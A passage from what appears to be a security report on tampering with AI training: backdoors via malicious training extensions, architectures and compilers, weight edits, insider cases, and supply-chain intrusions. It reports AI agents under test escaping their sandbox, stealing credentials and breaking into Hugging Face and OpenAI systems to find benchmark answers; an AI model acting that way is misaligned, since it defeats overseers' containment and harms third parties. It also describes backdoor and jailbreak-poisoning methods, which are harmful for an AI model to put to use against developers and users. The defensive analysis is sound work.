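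The stated strength of the amplification is also puzzling. Two hundred repeats with gradients enlarged five times make one image count as 1,000. Rahaman and colleagues equate this with 20% of the training data, but ImageNet has about 1.28 million images, so 1,000 is less than 0.1% of it. The 20% figure would be right for a dataset of 5,000 images. Either the extension repeated the image far more often than stated, or a much smaller share than 20% was enough.

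The extension can also steal the training settings, which in the experiments were the learning rate, the batch size, the type of optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and two others. The extension hid them in the finished model by making tiny changes to groups of weights, and the partner read them from the published file. If the developer offered only a query service, the extension instead trained the model to answer certain innocent-looking questions with code words, and nine queries revealed all five settings. Both methods recovered the settings without error in 19 pairings of model and dataset, with models of up to 7 billion weights. The two sides had agreed on short lists of possible values, 7,104 combinations in all, so the message was only 14 bits long.

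The value of the stolen settings is less clear. Rahaman and colleagues compared them with settings chosen at random from the same lists. For the 7-billion-weight model on one dataset, the perplexity was 11.0 with the stolen settings and 385 with the random ones. But a competent engineer would not choose a learning rate at random, and the random settings made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning, when its perplexity was 24.6. A comparison with published settings for similar models would show how much the thief gains.

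Both attacks require the developer to install the extension, perhaps because its name resembles that of a genuine tool, and an outside partner to share a secret with it. For the backdoor, the partner's image must also pass the developer's data filters, and the partner must later send triggered inputs to the finished model. Some attacks in the paper's appendices, such as slowing or spoiling training, need no partner. Most of the experiments ran as ordinary Python scripts. The team then built the attacks into ONNX Runtime and got identical results, because both versions used the same starting files and random numbers. This confirms that the attack works in real software, but it is not an independent replication.

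Five malware scanners raised no alarm about the extension because none had rules for this kind of program, as Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge. A viewer for inspecting the finished model's structure also showed nothing unusual, because the extension works during training and leaves no extra operations in the model. Two data filters identified most poisoned images when these made up 2.5% of the data, but missed the single poisoned image. A detector that used summaries of timing and internal activity did no better than chance. Signing a package would confirm who published it, but not what it does to the gradients.

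A defender can turn off extension interfaces that nobody uses. Rahaman and colleagues also suggest repeating some training steps on separate software and comparing the results. This can reveal the attack because an enlarged gradient produces different weights. However, different chips round numbers differently, so the comparison must allow for those differences without missing sabotage. Rahaman and colleagues leave testing this defence to future work.

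### Backdoors in the architecture

Retraining a model from random starting weights removes a backdoor that exists only in the old weights, but not one built into the architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), the attacker adds a path from the input image directly to a late layer. A fixed calculation on this path returns almost zero for ordinary images and a very large number if a small checkerboard is present. The large number overwhelms whatever the earlier layers computed. Gradient descent cannot change the calculation because it contains no weights.

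The researchers compared this with poisoned data and with weights edited by hand after training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. An attacker can train many models and release the best, so the researchers tried each attack 50 times and the table shows the most successful attempt.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
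| No attack | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Altered architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The three attacks differed much more once the victim trained the model further. In a test with traffic signs, one epoch of fine-tuning removed the hand-edited backdoor, the poisoned one faded slowly, and the architectural one persisted. When the victim discarded all the weights and retrained on a different dataset of faces, only the architectural backdoor remained.

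This durability comes with drawbacks for the attacker. Without knowing what the victim's weights will be, the attacker can use this backdoor to make the model wrong but cannot choose which wrong answer it gives. The backdoor also needs a route from the input to the output that bypasses most of the network, which a careful reader of the model's code could spot. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that automated searches for better architectures produce designs that people struggle to inspect, where a strange connection would attract less attention. They also found that training could cancel some versions of the backdoor, particularly if ordinary images triggered it too often.

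According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark labels the malicious parts of a model's structure, so researchers cannot easily measure whether a repair has removed all of them. Retraining is a safe remedy only if developers also check or rewrite the model code.

### Compilers that add what the source does not contain

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson demonstrated that a compiler can add behaviour that does not appear in the program's source code. Reading the source code of both the program and the compiler is therefore not enough to establish what the compiled program does, because the compiler was itself compiled and could have had behaviour added in the same way.

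Developers also compile machine learning models, usually to run them on a phone or in another product. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) applied Thompson's argument to model compilers by altering TVM, which is widely used. The altered compiler added a branch to the compiled model that returned the attacker's answer whenever the input contained a secret pattern of repetition. The attack succeeded 100% of the time and did not change answers to clean inputs. The backdoor appears only at compilation, so inspecting the training data, the architecture or the trained weights cannot reveal it. Retraining does not help if the developer then uses the same compiler.

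The image trigger had 300 bits of entropy, so someone who knew its general form would still have 2³⁰⁰ possibilities to try. The claim that nobody could find the trigger by sending inputs is therefore convincing for images. It is doubtful for text, because the text trigger had only 22 bits. At 1,000 inputs a second, a defender who knew its general form could try all 2²² possibilities (about 4.2 million) in about 70 minutes. An ordinary test set is still unlikely to contain the text trigger, since Clifford and colleagues found that it did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

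An attacker can reach this position when a user downloads a precompiled model or installs a compiler without its source. The attacker can also submit a backdoored component to an open-source compiler project, to add support for a new chip. Whether that succeeds depends on whether the maintainers read every line or only check that the component works.

Later research suggests that compilation can create a backdoor even when the compiler isn't malicious. Rahaman and colleagues cite *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2026), by Simin Chen and others, in which small numerical differences from compilation turn a benign model into a backdoored one. *ImpNet* mentions a related attack in which a backdoor stays dormant until someone converts the weights to a less precise number format. A developer who tests only the original model would miss both, so the tests should cover the version that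 users will receive. Even those tests would miss a backdoor like ImpNet's unless they included the trigger. Clifford and colleagues conclude that developers need a verifiable history of the compiler as well as of the data and the model.

### Edited weights and swapped models

An attacker who can write to storage can change the weights without interfering with training. In their policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne give this a lower priority than data poisoning because they expect it to be easy to detect. Setting many weights to zero leaves visible zeros in the file. Adding random noise raises the loss sharply, which shows up when someone compares it with the values logged for earlier checkpoints. They report no experiment, but the toy filter supports their claim about crude damage. Lowering the weight for "prize" from 1.39 to 0.39 raises the loss on the ten messages from 0.50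 to 0.60.

Targeted edits, by contrast, can leave the loss unchanged. Setting the rare word's weight to −20 leaves the loss at 0.50, because none of the ten messages contains that word. Evidence from real networks is mixed. The hand-edited backdoor in the architecture experiments lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points, which a developer with a record of the original's accuracy would notice. But when the (A)iSpy extension hid training settings in the weights, perplexity changed by at most 0.0024. Repeated training runs with different random numbers typically varied by 0.2 or more, over 80 times as much, so no loss curve would have revealed the edit. Those edits carried a 14-bit message and did not alter the model's behaviour, so they show that someone can change thousands of weights unnoticed, but not that a harmful backdoor can be as hard to notice.

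The fine-tuning results suggest that an edit is most dangerous after training ends. If one more epoch of training can erase a hand-edited backdoor, an attacker has good reason to wait until then. The final files, and any copies being sent to users, would therefore need more protection than a mid-training checkpoint.

Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. They do not test this case either, but the digit network in *BadNets* shows why benchmarks might not reveal the swap. It did as well on clean images as an untampered one, so someone who compared only the scores would have no reason to suspect anything.

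For such swaps, Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one of 8 billion weights changes a modern cryptographic checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same checksum. The developer calculates the checksum when the program saves the model, then recalculates and compares it before each later use. This detects a careful edit as reliably as a complete replacement, even if neither causes visible damage. The distinction between crude edits and swaps therefore matters less than Banerjee and Aarne suggest.

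The recorded checksum must be stored where the attacker cannot write, or the attacker can replace both the weights file and its checksum. It must also come from a file that is not already compromised. Malicious loss code and a malicious runtime act before the program saves the weights, so the checksum of a backdoored model would match at every later stage.

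## Reported cases of insiders

Some employees already have the access that researchers gave themselves in the experiments with tampered code. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, says an intern used his access to disrupt a training project. In most other prominent cases, the insider allegedly took information but did not tamper with models.

### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance dismissed the intern, a postgraduate student named Tian Keyu, in August 2024. The case became widely known in October, when rumours on Chinese social media led the company to issue a statement. Chen (2024), in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, and Wang and Jin (2024), in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, describe the statement, a later internal notice and the lawsuit. The statement, notice and lawsuit are not equally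 reliable as evidence.

| Claim | Origin | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| An intern maliciously interfered with a training task, and ByteDance dismissed him in August | Company statement, October 2024 | Confirmed by the company, denied by Tian |
| He altered code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources | Internal disciplinary notice, 5 November 2024 | Company allegation |
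| He should pay 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and 20,000 yuan in expenses, and apologise publicly | Civil suit accepted by the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing | A demand, not an award |
| The disruption involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars | Social media rumours | The company calls this exaggerated |

ByteDance's accounts of the damage seem to conflict. In its October statement, the company said the incident had no impact on the project or its business, according to Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. In its November notice, it accused Tian of disrupting a research project and wasting significant resources. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance admitted harm to a research project in its commercial technology team but said that "official projects" and other operations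 were unaffected, so the two accounts could both be true.

Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) that ByteDance demanded in its lawsuit was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. The sum is also compatible with the rumoured number of processors. At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, 8,000 processors use up $1.1 million in just under three days. A loss of $20 million would require all 8,000 to run uselessly for 52 days, which is most of June and July. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) still gave $10 million in damages as a fact in its headline, although the article began by saying only that the intern "may have caused some real damage".

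Nearly all the evidence against Tian comes from his former employer. His defence also reached the public mainly through company sources. An insider told Yicai that Tian had repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern for the code changes, and reported the alleged defamation to the police. He did not immediately answer emails from Mo and Goh, who covered the lawsuit for Reuters. A ruling would show how strong the company's evidence was, but none appears to have been reported.

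The press coverage also leaves out most of what a defender would want to know, including which code changed, whether anyone reviewed the changes, what permissions the intern had, and how ByteDance traced the changes to him. According to online rumours that Lv examined, the intern used malware connected with Hugging Face, but the company did not confirm this. The dates suggest that no more than three months passed between the first change and the dismissal, but it is unclear how much of that time passed before the company noticed a problem and how much it spent looking for the person responsible.

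If the allegation is true, someone with ordinary access and an ordinary grievance carried out the degradation. Tian was also a productive researcher. He was first author of a paper on image generation that won an award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The award is not evidence of whether he altered the code, but it suggests that a developer cannot rely on talent or commitment to the field as signs that an employee is trustworthy.

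### Copied files

Linwei Ding's case has gone further in court. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its supercomputing data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, he uploaded files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. During this period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China.

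Ding kept his job at Google for more than seven months after the last of these uploads. According to the US indictment of March 2024, Google discovered them in late December 2023, about 19 months after the first. It had learned that Ding had presented his company to investors in Beijing, and it then searched his network history. The records that could expose him had existed all along, but nobody had a reason to look at them. Prosecutors also said that an intern used Ding's identification card while he was in China so that he would appear to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

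In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, although the sentencing guidelines suggested six months at most. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him in October.

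Counts of the files taken by the former Google engineer range from more than 500 to more than 1,000. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) mentions about 14,000 pages, only 105 of which contained trade secrets, so the volume is a poor measure of the harm. His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material. The jury rejected this defence, but if the claim is correct, such wide access is also a security problem, because it makes a thief's reading harder to tell from normal work.

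Xuechen Li, an engineer who helped develop and train the chatbot Grok at Elon Musk's company xAI, faces a similar accusation in a civil suit. In its complaint of August 2025, xAI alleged that he copied confidential files in July, shortly after he sold about $7 million of company stock and accepted a job at its competitor OpenAI. The company said it discovered the copying within weeks by reviewing its security logs, and that Li admitted at a meeting in August that he had taken files and covered his tracks. A company has an obvious reason to check its logs when an employee leaves, which may partly explain why this alleged theft came to light so much sooner than Ding's.

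### A recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recording device plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked at the company as an engineer since July 2025, with using a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

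The details in the criminal complaint are allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Alfozan was not authorised to use the room, which only executives and their assistants could book. The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder, but cameras elsewhere filmed him nearby nearly a dozen times that month. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and looking behind the television on 5 October. That day he also left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his identification and a similar recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

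OpenAI said that it had used its own models to understand the device and work out where it came from. It also said it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to the Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The company made that statement no later than the second week of the FBI's investigation and limited it to what it knew "at this time". It called the recorder sophisticated, while prosecutors described a model sold on Amazon for $24. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software was the sophisticated part, since the complaint also lists questions to a chatbot about encryption and remote listening. OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card.

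The complaint dates the installation to about two days before the discovery, which would mean the company's security staff caught it quickly. But in November, prosecutors said they had found recordings of dozens of meetings and conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, some of which Alfozan had uploaded to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). If so, the recording had gone on for up to a month before anyone noticed.

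Prosecutors first called Alfozan a danger to national security, citing his contacts in Saudi Arabia, where he is a citizen. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, refused bail on 19 October because he might flee. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Tse released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying there was "no spy story" at present, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. A prosecutor said at the same hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the government also objects that the defence treats an ongoing investigation as finished. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

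The information that Ding, Li and Alfozan allegedly took could help someone tamper with a model, though none of them is accused of doing so. Documents about a training cluster show which software coordinates the chips, and conversations among executives may reveal what the company is about to train.

### Changed instructions at xAI

xAI said that in two incidents in 2025, employees changed Grok's behavior by editing its hidden instructions, the system prompt, without changing its weights. This is not sabotage of training, because it happens after training ends, but the access is similar. An employee edits a text file that determines what the model does, and the change takes effect unless a reviewer or a technical control stops it.

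In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking for approval. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change early on 14 May, but did not name the person. The company promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

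Outsiders have only xAI's word that nobody in charge had approved these changes. The changes are much better established than the alleged tampering at ByteDance, because anyone could see their effects. The public noticed the May change within hours because it affected ordinary conversations. Users would not have had the chance to notice if an insider had put the same political message in the weights behind a secret trigger, and publishing the instructions would not have revealed the message.

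### Cases that nobody counts

A good case report can establish that an insider did something and how others found out. It cannot establish how often insiders do such things. The number of public cases is roughly

N × d × p,

where N is the number of acts, d the share that someone discovers and p the share of discovered acts that become public. Nobody knows any of the three.

These cases also don't show that theft is more common than sabotage. Suppose companies discover half of all thefts but only one in twenty acts of sabotage, and every discovered act becomes public. Three known cases of taking information and one of sabotage would then correspond to about six thefts and twenty acts of sabotage. These rates are invented, but there is reason to expect that sabotage is discovered less often. Copying files often leaves a record in a log, and stolen information may resurface in a competitor's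 plans. A sabotaged run may look like an ordinary failure, such as the run that the Apertus team discarded, and a backdoor may produce no symptoms.

Whether a case becomes public depends on the interests of those involved. ByteDance made its October statement two months after dismissing Tian, when rumours had already spread. Without the rumours, the case might have stayed within the company, the university and the two anti-fraud associations to which ByteDance reported Tian. Criminal charges and lawsuits create public records, but a quiet dismissal may leave none. Companies may also prefer not to disclose a case that would reveal weak controls to customers or investors.

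The times to discovery are biased too. They range from hours for Grok to about 19 months for Ding, but undiscovered acts are left out, so an average over known cases will be too short. The accounts also change as courts examine them, and the most alarming claims have held up least well so far. ByteDance disputes the losses of tens of millions of dollars, Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions, and prosecutors have not produced evidence that Alfozan was a spy. Early reports are therefore better evidence of what someone did than of why they did it or how much it cost.

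A developer could learn more about how likely sabotage is to be detected by testing its own staff than by reading news reports. It could ask a few trusted engineers to make harmless changes to training code without telling their colleagues, then record how many changes the colleagues notice and how long that takes. If they caught only two out of twenty, the absence of known sabotage at that company would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

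## Reported intrusions through suppliers and shared platforms

Unlike insiders such as Linwei Ding, outsiders don't already have an account at the company they attack, and in most publicly known intrusions they got in through software or services that many AI developers share. Nearly all reports of these intrusions come from the victims or from companies that sell security products. The reports usually describe how the attackers got in, but include much less about what they did afterwards.

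### Early cases

In December 2022 an attacker compromised the daily test version of PyTorch, a framework that many developers use to train models. That version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. The attacker put a different package with the same name on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and Python's installer installed that one instead. According to PyTorch's notice, Linux machines that installed the test version between 25 and 30 December could have run a program that sent out passwords, private files and login keys; the stable version was not affected.

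Ray is a program that spreads computing work, including training, across many machines. Its interface for submitting jobs did not require a password, because its maker, Anyscale, intended it to run only inside a protected network. Some users left it open to the internet. Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks, reported in March 2024 that intruders had been using exposed Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency and collect credentials, a campaign it called ShadowRay. In November 2025 it reported a second wave, in which infected clusters searched for others to infect.

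Anyone who can submit a job to a training cluster can run code on the machines that hold the data and the weights. The ShadowRay intruders could therefore have altered models. Oligo warned of this but did not report finding an altered model.

### The first LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM is an open-source library, maintained by a company of the same name, that lets one program use models from many companies. It therefore often runs on machines that hold keys to several AI services. The security firm Snyk estimates that developers typically download the library millions of times a day.

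The attack in March 2026 began with Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM's release process used to check software for known weaknesses. Attackers released a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Infrastructure LiteLLM Supply Chain Poisoning Alert*. LiteLLM believes they used it to steal the credentials for publishing its packages. They then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's build process and leaving its public source code unchanged.

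The first of two malicious LiteLLM versions appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Some papers misdate the attack, but an independent warning about the two versions supports the company's date. Coopersmith posted it to a public security mailing list on 24 March, under the title *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026).

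The malicious code searched each machine for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. Trend Micro, a security vendor, counted more than 50 categories of secrets. It also found tools for spreading through a cluster of machines and running further commands later. An attacker with this access to a training machine could read or change anything that the machine's own programs could.

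At two million downloads a day, forty minutes would cover about 56,000 downloads, although many of these would have been of older versions. Projects that specified an exact earlier version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the software), which specified exact versions of its dependencies. LiteLLM says that it checked its previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, and that a second firm, Veria Labs, reviewed that work.

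### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor's statement confirms the route into the company, but the amount of data stolen is much less certain.

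The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. The malicious code in LiteLLM came from another group, TeamPCP, which security researchers believe had begun working with Lapsus$.

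According to Nolan, reports that the attackers obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects are unconfirmed. Two customers still took the possibility seriously. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects but began investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. OpenAI's investigation does not confirm that the data was exposed.

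The harm to Mercor's contractors has led to lawsuits. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a class action covering more than 40,000 people. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, describes at least seven class actions by late April, over data that included biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers.

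If the intruders read customers' files, they could have learned which skills a developer was trying to improve and how it wanted answers graded. This would help a competitor, or an attacker who wanted to write poisoned examples that looked like the real ones. An attacker with access to a contractor's systems could also insert such examples into the data it delivers to developers for training. None of these reports describes anyone inserting poisoned examples at Mercor.

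### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM's second compromise had a separate cause. On 27 May 2026, someone at the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to a system that runs its AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

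The agent system held a token for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM keeps its code, so that agents could propose changes. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited what it could do, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. Within minutes the attacker used that control to try to steal two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of those attempts.

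On 21 October the attacker changed the release process to take source code from a repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to allow more frequent releases, so any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other.

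Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported it 26 minutes later, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. Some malicious container images stayed up until 14:20. The release stole credentials and installed tools for controlling the machine remotely.

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own release process had built, signed and published the malicious version, so a customer who checked only the signature would have accepted it. In both attacks, the malicious package differed from the company's genuine source code, so comparing the two should have exposed the malicious code. The company had strengthened its release process after March, but this did not stop an attacker who held the owner's token.

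Between these two attacks, a wider campaign put malicious code in more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including Mistral AI's Python library for connecting to its models. Researchers at the security firm Aikido found the malicious versions on 11 May. The code ran whenever a program loaded the Mistral library, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the incident advised anyone who had loaded it to treat every secret on the machine as stolen. The library sends requests to Mistral's models and does not contain their weights, so the incident is not evidence that anyone altered a Mistral model.

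### Hugging Face and the agents from OpenAI

In July 2026, intruders entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts the Apertus weights, by using a malicious dataset to run their code on a machine that processes uploaded datasets. They then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The attack in this dataset targeted the software that read it, and could have worked even if nobody had trained a model on the data. A developer that accepts outside data has to guard against this kind of attack as well as poisoned training data.

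When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not whose they were. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its models, which it had been testing for their ability to exploit software weaknesses. The models had escaped from an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test.

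Many of the agents were stuck on the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online. The credentials allowed anyone who held them to change files, and other agents used such credentials in breaking into the platform.

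Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That averages about 160 an hour around the clock. Most failed, but the agents could keep trying without rest. Speed alone does not explain the result, because the agents also used exposed service credentials, as human intruders long have. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that these credentials accounted for most of what the agents achieved once they could run code.

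In July Hugging Face described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to OpenAI's August account, the agents also ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset on the site.

Hugging Face said it had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. For public models and datasets, it made the weaker claim that it had found no evidence of tampering. Confirming that no model had changed would require comparing the model files with checksums that the intruders could not have edited. The company published its statement three days after the last recorded action, while it was still assessing the damage. Still, the agents wanted test answers, and altering a public model would not have helped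 them get any.

The agents also attacked OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached credentials for cloud services. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products. A security alert on 19 July led to the discovery. An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May but had not recognised their importance.

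OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model involved in this episode, and training then reinforced this behaviour. The company thinks this may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in the July test. This does not count as sabotage because the fault was in OpenAI's own training and no intruder caused it.

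### The claim about DeepSeek R1

In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) claim that a model was deliberately altered. Pliny is the pseudonym of someone known for writing jailbreaks, prompts that make chatbots ignore their safety rules. According to Banerjee and Aarne's account of the claim, Pliny put malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

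Banerjee and Aarne treat this as an established case of a backdoor, but they cite only the claimants' own post. The claim is plausible, since experiments have planted simple backdoors with a few hundred documents, but no independent confirmation appears to exist.

To establish the claim, someone would have to show that R1's training data included the text and that the text caused the behaviour. DeepSeek published the model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can test only the behaviour. A successful jailbreak is weak evidence because R1's safeguards were poor to begin with. Cisco reported in January 2025 that an automated method had got past them on all 50 harmful prompts tested. DeepSeek's public chatbot could also search the web, so it might have found the planted text while answering rather than learned it in training.

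In a better test, researchers would run the published weights on a machine with no internet connection. They would add the planted phrase to one set of harmful requests and an equally odd but unrelated phrase to another, then compare how often the model complied. They would repeat this on a model whose training ended before the text appeared online. If only R1 complied more often when given the planted phrase, the claim would be much more convincing.

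### Counting exposed systems

Several security companies have counted weaknesses that attackers could use, such as leaked credentials or unprotected servers. All of these companies sell products that address the weaknesses they count, so they have a reason to define a weakness broadly, although this does not make their figures wrong.

In December 2023 Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for strings formatted like Hugging Face tokens and tested whether each one worked. It reported 1,681 valid tokens, 655 of which allowed changes to files. The method is sound because it separates live tokens from expired ones. The count is now out of date, but people still leave such tokens in public, as OpenAI's agents showed when they found 14 in July 2026.

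Protect AI, which scans models on Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had checked 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Some model files can run code when a user opens them, and scanners look for code that could do harm, but many harmless files also contain such code. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the 4.47 million versions, it would produce about 45,000 false alarms.

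CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a repository that impersonated OpenAI and installed a program for stealing credentials. Scanning the stored files would not have found the program, because it was downloaded from elsewhere when a user ran the repository's code. Hugging Face removed the repository after the security firm HiddenLayer reported it. The article's figure of 244,000 affected users is unverified. If it comes from a download counter, it would include automated downloads and people who never ran the code.

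In September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts requests. Only 2% required a login at the level of the web connection (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). Some of the rest may check for a key inside the application, and others may be decoys or home computers running a free model with nothing worth stealing.

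The antivirus company Kaspersky detected 19,484 malicious open-source packages in 2025, 37% more than the 14,197 it found in 2024, according to Business Standard. These figures cover open-source software in general, and better detection could account for some of the increase.

An exposed endpoint is compromised only if an attacker finds the weakness, tries to use it and succeeds. To change a model, the attacker also needs access to its files and a reason to change them. Suppose attackers try a tenth of 36,769 exposed endpoints, get into half of those, and find that one in a hundred holds a model under development. They would reach about 18 such models. These rates are invented and the true number could be far higher or lower, so the number of exposed endpoints alone is a poor guide to how many models attackers could reach. Even a low count is not reassuring, because the October attack on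 LiteLLM required only one exposed key.

### What the attackers wanted

| Case | Entry | Access gained | Did anyone show an altered model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch test version, 2022 | Dependency with a duplicate name | Credentials and private files | No |
| ShadowRay, reported 2024 | Ray clusters open to the internet | Computing power, credentials | No, though the access would have allowed it |
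| ShadowRay's return, 2025 | Same | Computing power, control of clusters | No |
| DeepSeek R1, claimed 2025 | Text in public repositories | None needed | Claimed, not confirmed |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Malicious version of a security scanner (suspected) | Publishing rights, then users' credentials | No |
| Mercor, 2026 | Malicious version of LiteLLM | Company and contractor data, possibly customers' training data | No |
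| Mistral AI's library, May 2026 | Malicious version of the library | Credentials on users' machines | No |
| Fake OpenAI repository, 2026 | Users ran its code | Credentials on users' machines | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Malicious dataset | Internal datasets, credentials, several clusters | No; the company found no evidence of tampering |
| OpenAI's research cluster, July 2026 | Its own agents under test | Administrator access, cloud credentials | No |
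| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked key that nobody cancelled | Publishing rights, then users' credentials | No |

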